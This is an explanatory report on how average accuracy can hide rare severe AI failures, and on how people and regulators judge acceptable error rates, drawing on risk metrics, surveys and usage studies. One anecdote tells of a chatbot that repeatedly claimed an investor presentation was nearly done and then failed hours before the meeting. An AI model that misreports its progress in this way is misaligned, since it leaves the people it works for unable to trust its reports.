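# Average accuracy and rare severe failures: how people, companies and regulators judge whether an AI tool is safe enough

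## How can a tool be right on average and still be risky?

Developers usually sum up how well an artificial intelligence (AI) tool works by its average accuracy, the share of answers or tasks it gets right over a whole test set or period of use. A medical chatbot might answer 98% of exam questions correctly, and a coding assistant might finish 90% of the jobs in a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Average accuracy is easy to compare across tools, and if all of a tool's mistakes are minor, it is almost all a buyer needs. But it counts a wrong date in a summary the same as a wrong dose on a prescription, so a tool with an excellent score can still occasionally do serious harm.

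Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from engineers and financiers, who worked on it long before chatbots existed. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which takes many of its examples from nuclear power, reduces risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Average accuracy measures only likelihood, and it combines all kinds of errors into one figure.

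### Two tools compared

Suppose two tools each answer 100,000 questions from pharmacists, and each minor error does 1 unit of harm. Tool A makes 2,000 minor errors and no severe ones. Tool B makes 500 minor errors and 5 severe ones, and each severe error does 200 units of harm.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 98% | 99.495% | B |
| Expected harm over 100,000 uses | 2,000 | 1,500 | B |
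| Average harm in the worst 0.1% of uses | 1 | 10.95 | A |
| Worst single case | 1 | 200 | A |

Accuracy depends only on how often a tool fails, not on severity, which is how much harm a failure does. Expected harm accounts for both by multiplying each outcome's probability by its harm and adding the results. For Tool B, that is 0.005 × 1 plus 0.00005 × 200, or 0.015 per use, compared with 0.02 for Tool A. Two thirds of Tool B's expected harm comes from five uses out of 100,000.

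Tool B's lead on expected harm is fragile. Its total is 500 plus five times the harm assigned to a severe error, so it exceeds Tool A's 2,000 if that figure is above 300. The figure is a judgment, and reasonable people could assign an injured patient 200 or 350. The ranking also flips if the figure stays at 200 but Tool B makes eight severe errors instead of five. Those three extra errors would lower its accuracy from 99.495% to 99.492%, a change too small to notice on a scoreboard.

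Kaplan and Garrick disliked multiplying probability by consequence because the product makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance, which they called "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred to keep the full curve, which gives the chance of reaching each level of harm. Suppose tool A has a 2% chance per use of doing 1 unit of harm and no chance of doing more. Tool B has only about a 0.5% chance of doing at least 1 unit, but a 0.005% chance of doing 200. A single number can't show that the two curves cross, with A more likely to cause some harm and B more likely to cause severe harm.

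### Measuring the tail

The far end of such a curve is called the tail. Tail risk is the chance and severity of the rare, most harmful failures, which an average can hide. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that when a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, a safety researcher learns more from the one case in a thousand it got wrong than from the score. This is right for Tool B but matters little for Tool A, because Tool A's failures are all alike and counting them is enough to describe them.

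Banks and insurers have long measured the risk of rare, large losses. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with some stated probability, such as 99.9%. It works badly here because it doesn't distinguish the two tools. Value at risk at 99.9% is 1 for both, since fewer than one use in a thousand does more harm than that with either. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm in a given worst fraction of cases. Unlike value at risk, it includes the size of the harms beyond the threshold. The worst 0.1% of 100,000 uses is 100 uses. For Tool B these are the 5 severe errors and 95 of the minor ones, so the CVaR is (5 × 200 + 95 × 1) / 100 = 10.95. For Tool A they are 100 minor errors, so the CVaR is 1.

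Which tool looks worse depends on the fraction of uses counted. Over the worst 1% of uses, Tool B still looks worse, at 1.5 against 1. Over the worst 5%, it looks better, at 0.3 against 0.4, because the five severe errors are averaged over 5,000 uses. The two tools tie at 1.5%. A CVaR quoted without its fraction therefore means very little, and someone who prefers one tool has some room to choose a fraction that favors it.

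One pair of real AI models swapped places like this in *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026). The researchers put 901 socially sensitive prompts to each of eleven language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Three AI models graded the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical lapses and unreliability, and the researchers compared each model's mean score with its average over the worst 5% of prompts, a measure called CVaR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463, where lower is better) but a slightly worse CVaR (3.782 against 3.499). The other nine models ranked the same on both measures. This is mild evidence of swapping, because models with good means mostly had good CVaRs too, and the researchers warn that close neighbours in their ranking may be statistically indistinguishable. The scores are also grades on a test, not measurements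 of harm in the world. With 901 prompts, the worst 5% is only about 45, and a failure as rare as Tool B's severe errors, one in 20,000, would probably never have come up.

### What happens at scale

A failure rate describes a single use, but the total harm a tool does also depends on how often it is used. If pharmacists ask Tool B a million questions a day, it makes about 50 severe errors a day. A pharmacist who asks ten questions a day will meet a severe error about once every five and a half years, and about five in six such pharmacists will see none in a given year. They will notice the minor errors, which come every five days with Tool A and every twenty with Tool B, so most users would report that Tool B is better.

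The same arithmetic applies to far smaller rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which averages one harmful output a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a failure that only one prompt in a hundred million triggers. A test with a million prompts would have about a 99% chance of missing it, but ten billion prompts in use would trigger it about a hundred times. Such volumes are realistic, since OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

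Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, are the best-known case of a tool that scores well on accuracy and is used at enormous volume. The startup Oumi checked 4,326 searches for The New York Times, using a benchmark of factual questions, and found the summaries 91% accurate in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gives about 225 billion wrong summaries a year from the same error rate. Nine percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so Chandler's figure is consistent with that rate only if about half of all searches produce a summary.

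Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. If the test questions are harder than ordinary searches, both totals are too high, perhaps by a lot. The totals also count minor and serious errors alike. One of the newspaper's examples is a summary that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, when it opened in 1986. Billions of errors like that are a nuisance, but the totals don't show how many of the others concern subjects such as medicines, where a mistake could do serious harm.

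A tool can also be compared with a human baseline, which is the error or accident rate of the people it assists or replaces. Oumi's test had no such comparison, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that it therefore leaves open whether users would have found better answers through ordinary search results. A human baseline includes rare severe errors as well as an average error rate. Suppose pharmacists answering the same 100,000 questions unaided would make 3,000 minor errors and 2 severe ones. Tool B would easily beat them on accuracy and expected harm (1,500 against 3,400), but it would make more than twice as many severe errors.

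### Errors that every copy shares

Two sets of decisions can have the same error rate but very different worst days if the errors in one set happen together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each decide one case a day and get 1% of cases wrong. If the staff in each clinic make mistakes independently, about ten patients a day are affected, and the number is rarely far from ten. Now suppose all the clinics use copies of one model that, in an extreme case, makes no mistakes for ninety-nine days and then gets all 1,000 cases wrong on the hundredth, perhaps because of a faulty update. The average is still ten mistakes a day. A second opinion from another clinic, which would have caught most of the staff's mistakes, would not help on the hundredth day because every copy of the model is wrong.

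When many decision-makers rely on the same model, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed formally in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy evaluators who err independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of a shared model as perfectly correlated across institutions. That is a little too strong for chatbots, which often vary their answers to the same question, but copies of a chatbot do share blind spots. People's errors are not perfectly independent either, since people learn from the same textbooks. One advantage of a shared model is that a developer who finds a fault can repair every copy at once.

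Buying from a different supplier helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

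Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set, around 20% got none. If all the firms shared one ranking, 75% would get none. Each firm rejects the same share of applicants in all three cases, so a firm that audits only itself would see no difference.

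It is debatable how much of this agreement should cause concern. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear depending on how the analyst defines independence. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the 60% may reflect the questions. This caveat applies only to comparisons between different models, so it doesn't lessen the risk of shared errors among the thousand clinics that run the same model.

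### Whether anyone can tell when

Tool B's risk also depends on where its five severe errors fall. Suppose they all occur among 200 questions about doses for newborns, and the pharmacists know this. The pharmacists can then answer those questions themselves, which is 0.2% of the work. If they answer correctly, Tool B's expected harm drops from 1,500 to 500 or slightly less, its worst case drops to 1, and it matches or beats Tool A in every row of the table. If the five errors are scattered with no pattern, someone has to review all 100,000 answers to catch them, or 20,000 answers for each severe error. Kaplan and Garrick counted simple awareness as a safeguard for the same reason, since a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it.

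In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing files. They point out that an agent that always fails on the same kind of task can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

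A tool could in principle help by attaching a confidence to each answer, but the confidence has to vary in the right way. Tool A could report 98% confidence in every answer and be exactly right on average, and its users would still have no idea which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that stated confidence has come to match overall success rates better in recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures improved on the customer-service benchmark, but showed no clear gain on the one with more open-ended tasks. Some tools are also erratic on a single question. AI Overviews can answer a search correctly and then answer the same search wrongly seconds later, so even a user who has checked once cannot rely on the result. (Running a task several times and counting only unbroken success, a measure called pass^k, is one way to test for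 this.)

Public debate tends to mix up how often a tool fails, how badly it fails, and whether anyone can tell when it has failed. The argument over AI Overviews is typical. The 91% figure and Google's complaint about the benchmark both concern how often the tool fails, while the museum's opening date concerns how badly it fails. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, was asking about detection when he said, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" A better score would not have answered his question. In Oumi's tests, the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56% while accuracy also rose.

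Users see small errors the few times they use a tool, but almost never a severe one, and they often cannot tell whether an answer is wrong without looking it up. Companies see much more. OpenAI, for instance, estimates failure rates from about 200,000 conversations per model, but a sample of that size would most likely not include a one-in-a-million failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that tests that search for severe failures find them but do not show how common they are. Regulators depend heavily on what companies disclose and what outsiders find. For example, the OECD's international incident monitor has an entry on AI Overviews, *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), that is based on the newspaper's own investigation.

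## How much error do people accept from AI, in surveys and in use?

Researchers can measure how much risk people accept by asking them or by observing what they do. For AI, the two methods seem to produce very different results. In most surveys, people want AI to make fewer mistakes than a trained human, and some want it to make none. Chatbots make plenty of mistakes, but many people still use them. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), 49% of US adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% two years earlier.

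### Watching people and asking them

The American engineer Chauncey Starr set out the first method, now called revealed preference, in 1969. He compared death rates from activities such as skiing and technologies such as electric power with their estimated benefits, and assumed that society had accepted the existing balance between the two. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those that others impose on them.

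The advantage of revealed preference is that people bear the consequences of their choices. But it assumes that they know the risks and have a reasonable alternative. The first assumption fails for a tool with rare severe errors. A pharmacist who uses Tool B from the previous section will usually go years without seeing a severe error. If she keeps using it, that shows she accepts the minor errors, but it is almost no evidence of whether she would accept the severe ones.

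In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tried the other method, stated preference. They asked people in Oregon to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much safer each ought to be. The participants thought many of them were too risky as they were, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's premise that society had accepted them. Surveys can also cover risks that people never notice and tools that don't exist yet. Their weakness is that someone can demand a perfect tool on a questionnaire without having to pay for it or go without any tool until it arrives.

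### Medical tools

In the most careful survey of acceptable error rates for medical AI, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, 2026) mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain to refer as emergencies, making a similar decision for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Respondents learned how well humans do each task, then gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

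Physicians and the public both wanted the AI to beat the humans on all three tasks. In the chest pain example, a nurse refers 84 of 100 true emergencies. Physicians wanted the AI to refer 95, and the public wanted it to refer all 100. Of 100 patients who don't need a referral, the nurse refers 66 anyway, and both groups wanted the AI to refer only 50. If 1,000 people with chest pain ask for help and 100 of them have a real emergency, the standards work out as follows:

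| | Emergencies missed, out of 100 | Unnecessary referrals, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 16 | 594 |
| Physicians' standard for AI | 5 | 450 |
| Public's standard for AI | 0 | 450 |
| A tool that refers everyone | 0 | 900 |

The last row shows why zero missed cases is a weak standard by itself. In University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that a developer can easily build an AI that never misses a serious disease by making it call everyone sick. The Swedish public also set a limit on false alarms, which would rule out that tool, but they set the two limits separately and never had to trade one against the other. A tool that missed one emergency and made 90 unnecessary referrals would fail their standard, while a tool that missed none and made 450 would pass. The second tool catches one more emergency but sends 360 more people to hospital unnecessarily,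 which may well be worth it for chest pain.

A group figure of exactly 100 is presumably a median, in which case at least half of the public respondents allowed no missed cases. Only 31% of the public sample (about 155 people) and 45% of the physicians replied. People with strong views for or against AI may have been more likely to reply. Stating the nurse's performance may also have raised the answers, because people naturally want a new tool to do better than the nurse. This is still better evidence than most. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that earlier studies often relied on panels of people who had already signed up to take surveys.

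Hospital staff gave a similar answer in a much rougher poll in Copenhagen, described in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023). A radiology department had just started using an AI tool to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and the tool misclassified its first patient. The team was surprised by how sceptical it suddenly became. At a morning meeting, it asked the department's radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators "How often may AI models make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis?", after asking the same about human readers. The average answers were 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans. In an earlier test, the tool had disagreed with experts 13% of the time, and human readers had done so 10–14% of the time. The staff would therefore accept roughly the error rate human readers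 already had, but only about half the tool's.

That poll deserves little weight. It had 45 respondents, and the researchers excluded one who would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. A rough recalculation from the published figures suggests that the gap would then no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p about 0.07). The poll also did not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones, so a respondent who said 5% might have had either kind in mind.

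Dermatologists want a lower error rate from AI that advises them than from AI that helps people with less training. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. For a tool that supports a dermatologist's own diagnosis, 52% wanted an error rate at least as low as the best dermatologist's. For a tool that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, only 38% wanted this, and 32% would accept the error rate of an average dermatologist or worse. This makes some sense, because a mediocre tool helps a non-specialist more. But only 16% of those invited took part, and dermatologists have an interest in how good a machine must be before it does their work. In an earlier survey, 63% wanted AI to do as well as the best dermatologist, so expectations may be falling,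 though two small samples can't establish that.

In the interview studies that *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* brings together, patients, clinicians and researchers all regarded high accuracy as essential, but they too disagreed about the minimum. Some wanted AI to work "flawlessly", while some researchers were suspicious of very high accuracy.

One large survey seems to contradict all this. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) used conjoint analysis. They had 1,027 Danes choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six ways, then estimated from the choices how much each feature mattered. Whether a physician had final responsibility carried 46.8% of the weight, and the quality of the explanation carried 27.3%. Accuracy carried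 6.6%, less than testing for discrimination (14.8%).

But the least accurate system in the conjoint survey was as good as a physician, so the survey can't show that Danes would tolerate a tool that was worse than a person. It does show that they had little interest in accuracy beyond the human level compared with other things. Moving from "equally good" to "significantly better" than a physician raised a system's appeal by about 0.6 points on the survey's scale, while giving a physician the responsibility raised it by 3.8. The Swedes who demanded better-than-human AI might have been just as willing to give up some of that accuracy for something else, but nobody gave them that choice.

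### Everyday decisions

People trade accuracy against other features, such as cost and speed, when a survey offers them the choice. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, asked more than 4,000 people in the United States whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to make a decision about them. The decision was whether they would win a coffee shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a clinical trial of a promising treatment or pay a traffic fine. The researchers assigned each person a human or an algorithm at random, described how the two compared on features such as cost, speed and accuracy, and offered the chance to switch.

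When respondents knew neither error rate and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. The preference was about as strong when both error rates were low (60%) or both were high (64%). But it was easy to overcome. In their Brookings summary, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch report that 74% picked the more accurate option when one had a high error rate and the other a low one. Overall, respondents chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time. *In Praise of Computation* also reports a roughly even split between humans and algorithms across a range of settings.

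Money mattered even more than accuracy. Only 26% chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy when the price was the same, but 42% did when the algorithm offered a better deal. The error rate a person accepts therefore depends on what else comes with it, which is a problem for any attempt to find the acceptable rate. The survey is also limited evidence about severe failures, because it left out decisions such as criminal sentencing, and most of its respondents stood to lose no more than a loan or a few hundred dollars.

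### Driverless cars

Driving is the setting where researchers have asked most directly how safe a machine must be. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, 1,745 Americans used a slider to give the lowest level of safety at which they would take a ride, from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver from a ride-sharing company.

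In one survey, only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that most people think they drive better than average. Asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, respondents gave a median answer of 66%. Someone that safe would be right to refuse a car that avoids only 10% of accidents. Respondents who rated their own driving higher demanded safer cars, and this rating predicted their answers better than age or gender did.

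The first study's scale did not let people rate themselves below average. It also ignored that most drivers can have fewer accidents than the mean if a minority cause a large share of them. The second study, with 896 people, therefore asked for percentiles, such as "safer than 75% of drivers". Only half of all drivers can be above the median, yet the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. As in the first study, people with higher opinions of their own driving wanted safer cars, and most respondents were stricter with a self-driving car than with a human driver.

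In the third study, the researchers tried to correct the inflated self-ratings by telling about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves at driving and other things. These participants rated themselves lower, at about the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd, and lowered the standard they set for human drivers. But their standard for self-driving cars did not fall detectably. This counts against the idea that people reject the cars mainly because they overrate themselves. Some of the demand for safety seems to be specific to machines, an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm that performs as well as a person.

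The 11% figure is probably too low. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in the first study read the scale as a percentile. If so, someone who chose 50 wanted a car as good as the typical driver, but the analysis would count them as demanding half as many accidents. The second study's instructions were also confusing, because they illustrated safety with lifetime risks of death and then asked for a percentile. A small group of 19 enthusiasts would ride in a self-driving car that was among the worst 1% of drivers, while only one person would ride with a human driver that bad.

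An earlier survey in China produced the often-repeated figure that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe as human drivers. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes how Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin. Half judged a series of fatality rates for human-driven vehicles, and half judged rates for self-driving ones. The researchers got the figure by comparing the rates each group would accept.

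Half of the survey's respondents accepted self-driving cars only at a fatality rate 350 times lower than the actual global rate of 17.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If the ratio of four or five applies here, the group asked about human driving wanted it to be about 70 to 90 times safer than it is. Yet people in Tianjin travel by road every day. Their answers may reflect a sincere wish for safer roads, but they don't predict which vehicles people will refuse to ride in. The comparison between the two groups is more useful than either group's threshold, because both groups faced the same unrealistic question. Even that comparison comes from a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach.

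Later work supports the general pattern more than any particular number. The literature review in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which most respondents rated their own driving above average, and 2020 experiments in which matching human safety was far from enough for public acceptance. It also notes that surveys usually ask how dangerous automated cars seem but seldom ask how dangerous surrounding drivers seem. Shariff and colleagues warn that people's behaviour could differ substantially from what they say about cars they have never used.

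### Aviation-grade safety

The most demanding answer comes from an Australian survey of 933 people, in which 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). As Noetel describes it, the question was about AI systems in general, not about how many wrong answers a chatbot may give or whether people would stop using tools that fell short.

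Noetel compares the result with a risk of death of one in 30 million per flight, and with forecasters' estimates of a 2–12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The 4,000 in the title comes from this comparison. But a flight lasts a few hours and the forecasts cover most of a century, so the ratio depends on how one converts between them. The gap would be very large on any sensible conversion, but it is between airline safety and the chance of a catastrophe, so it doesn't bear on whether a medical tool that errs 5% of the time is good enough.

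Other questions in the survey are more informative because they included a trade-off. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Taken at face value, these answers show that many people would give up large benefits to avoid even an unlikely outcome if it is extremely severe. But the questions were hypothetical, and few people have practice weighing a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

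### Continuing to use tools that make mistakes

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, based on diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Many participants felt that AI had made them more capable. For those participants, errors did not change usage much, even when the errors had real consequences.

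One participant, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly replied that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much larger things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student got investment advice based on an invented figure. He noticed the error only after a long conversation. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he said, and he was no more cautious afterwards.

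These people are weighing errors against benefits, which most of the surveys did not ask anyone to do. But the sample is biased, because the study recruited daily users and so missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. Four of the nine researchers, including the first author, work at Google or its Jigsaw unit, and Google sells a chatbot. The users eventually noticed and survived both failures, so the study can't show how people would respond to a disaster or to an error they never discovered.

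National surveys also find that people use chatbots despite their errors. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever get news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. However, only 3% of adults often get news from chatbots, and 1% prefer them to other sources. Someone who occasionally reads a chatbot's summary may accept a high error rate because little depends on it.

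### Over-reliance

Using an unreliable tool is reasonable if the user checks the answers that matter. Over-reliance means checking a tool's output less than its error rate calls for. Surveys of noticed errors are a poor guide to over-reliance. Haner's 57% figure doesn't measure how often people check, because people can only report the inaccuracies they caught. A user who checks nothing and knows little about the subject may report no errors.

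How much checking is enough depends on how severe the errors are as well as how often they occur. Tool B makes one severe error in 20,000 answers, so spending a minute checking each answer would take more than 330 hours for every severe error caught. Few people would spend that long to avoid a wrong museum date, but a hospital might to avoid a fatal dose. Users who skip the checks will usually see nothing go wrong, so they learn to see checking as a waste of time.

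Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment at the university that tested what happens when people see a wrong prediction in a serious setting. Morey, Rayo and Woods gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten patient cases each. Participants saw vital signs and test results, and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient was heading for an emergency. In some cases they also saw an AI's prediction, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

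Accurate predictions improved performance by 50–60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means that participants became more worried about stable patients than about those in danger. They could see the patient data, and in some cases the AI's own notes did not support its prediction, but the notes made very little difference. Participants mostly followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

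Those numbers show how an average can favour a tool that makes the worst cases worse. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and it improves a nurse's performance by 55% when it is right but cuts it by 100% when it is wrong. The average effect is 0.95 × 55 minus 0.05 × 100, a gain of about 47%. That is a large improvement, but in the 5% of cases where the AI is wrong, the nurse misses an emergency that they might have spotted alone. The nurses a hospital relies on to catch the AI's mistakes have already been influenced by the AI.

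The experiment is limited because most participants were students, the patients were not real, and no one's job was at stake. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) cites experiments from 2000 in which people who were accountable for accuracy checked an automated aid more often and made fewer errors. But hospitals will usually buy tools that are right more often than the AI in this experiment, which was designed to include bad predictions. Nurses might have even less reason to suspect an occasional bad prediction from those tools.

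### Different standards for different stakes

Several findings suggest that people apply strict standards where errors have serious consequences and looser ones elsewhere, which would partly explain the gap between surveys and use. Besanson and Todeschini surveyed English-speaking adults online in 2024, and 170 of them answered questions about both work and personal life. Accurate AI was extremely important to 24.1% at work and 8.8% in personal life. Including those who called it very important, the shares were 67% and 33%. But respondents rated importance without giving an acceptable error rate, so each could decide what "accurate" meant. The paper's figures for missing answers are also inconsistent. It lists about 14% of the 300 participants as missing each question, so at most about 28% could lack a complete pair, but it reports 43%.

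Bambauer and Risch found a smaller effect, with 56.4% of participants choosing the algorithm for the gift card and 44% for the traffic fine. Swedish physicians' use of AI seems to largely match their survey answers. The University of Gothenburg reports that just over seven in ten had tried chat-based AI tools, but few used them for clinical decisions.

Other evidence doesn't fit. In the Danish conjoint survey, whether a hospital used AI only for less severe diseases or also for very severe ones carried just 1.5% of the weight, the least of the six features. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that Americans also use chatbots to help make their own diagnoses, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. That doesn't show the information is correct, but it does show people using AI for diagnosis, which is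 a high-stakes use.

People may accept different amounts of error partly because they compare AI with different alternatives. The Swedish respondents were comparing it with a nurse. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight is probably comparing it with a web search, or with waiting until morning. The same person could, without contradiction, want an AI that replaces the nurse to catch all 100 emergencies and be glad of a chatbot that catches 80. Control matters too, as Starr's comparison of chosen and imposed risks suggests. A chatbot user decides whether to ask and whether to act on the answer, but a patient sent home by a hospital's software has no such choice.

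So the standards people state in surveys and the ones they apply in use conflict less than they first appear to, and the remaining conflict is over severe errors that users don't expect. Someone who uses a chatbot knowing that it is sometimes wrong has accepted the errors she knows about, but her continued use isn't consent to a one-in-20,000 chance of a dangerous answer that nobody told her about. For errors like that, survey answers are a better guide to what people want, even though their exact thresholds are unreliable.

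Making a physician responsible may also protect people less than they expect. Danish respondents put far more weight on this than on extra accuracy, presumably because they expect the physician to catch the AI's mistakes. In the Ohio State experiment, people with clinical training failed to catch the mistakes when the AI was most wrong.

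## Why can one strange failure outweigh a good average?

Every failure lowers average accuracy by the same small amount, but people don't give every failure the same weight. How much a failure changes someone's opinion of a tool depends on how dangerous it was, how odd it looked and whether a machine or a person made the mistake. Psychologists have offered several explanations, not all of which agree. Some attribute the reaction to errors in reasoning, but a strange failure can also be good evidence that a tool is worse than it seemed.

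### Dread and unfamiliarity

The oldest explanation comes from research on hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises it. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether people choose to expose themselves and how quickly the harm appears. Most of the qualities fell into two groups. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The public tended to rate a hazard as riskier the higher it scored on dread, while experts' ratings followed estimates of annual deaths fairly closely.

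Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals of wider danger. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more alarm, because people take it as a sign that nobody controls the technology and that worse will follow. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed no one at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and enormous costs for the whole industry. Slovic therefore thought it could be worth spending more to prevent such accidents than their direct harm would justify.

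AI tools fit Slovic's category of unknown risks well, since they are new and even their developers often can't explain a particular error. Whether people dread them presumably depends on what the tools are used for. Slovic's work therefore suggests that a strange error will cause the most alarm when people can easily imagine a fatal version of it. But Slovic compared whole technologies, so his work can't show how one error changes a person's view of one tool.

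### Losing confidence in a machine

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied that question in five experiments with 2,367 people (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015). In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school and used details such as test scores to predict how well past students had done. A statistical model predicted this too. Each participant saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, how 15 of their own did, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

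The model predicted more accurately than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90–97% larger when ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the people who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw that the model's were more accurate.

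In the first experiment, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had watched the model make predictions rated it at 2.49. People's confidence in their own predictions differed much less, averaging 2.70 among those who had seen no predictions and 2.47 among those who had seen their own results. That smaller difference could be due to chance.

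Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. People who had seen no predictions expected it to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but it did so about 18% of the time, judging by the bonuses it would have earned. People who had watched it expected 28%, which was still too optimistic. Their mistake was to abandon the model for something worse. Participants who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human, even though those who had seen both the model's predictions and their own expected the model to come this close more often than they would (37% against 32%). In the first experiment, relying on their own predictions would have cost people about 40 cents of a $1.78 bonus.

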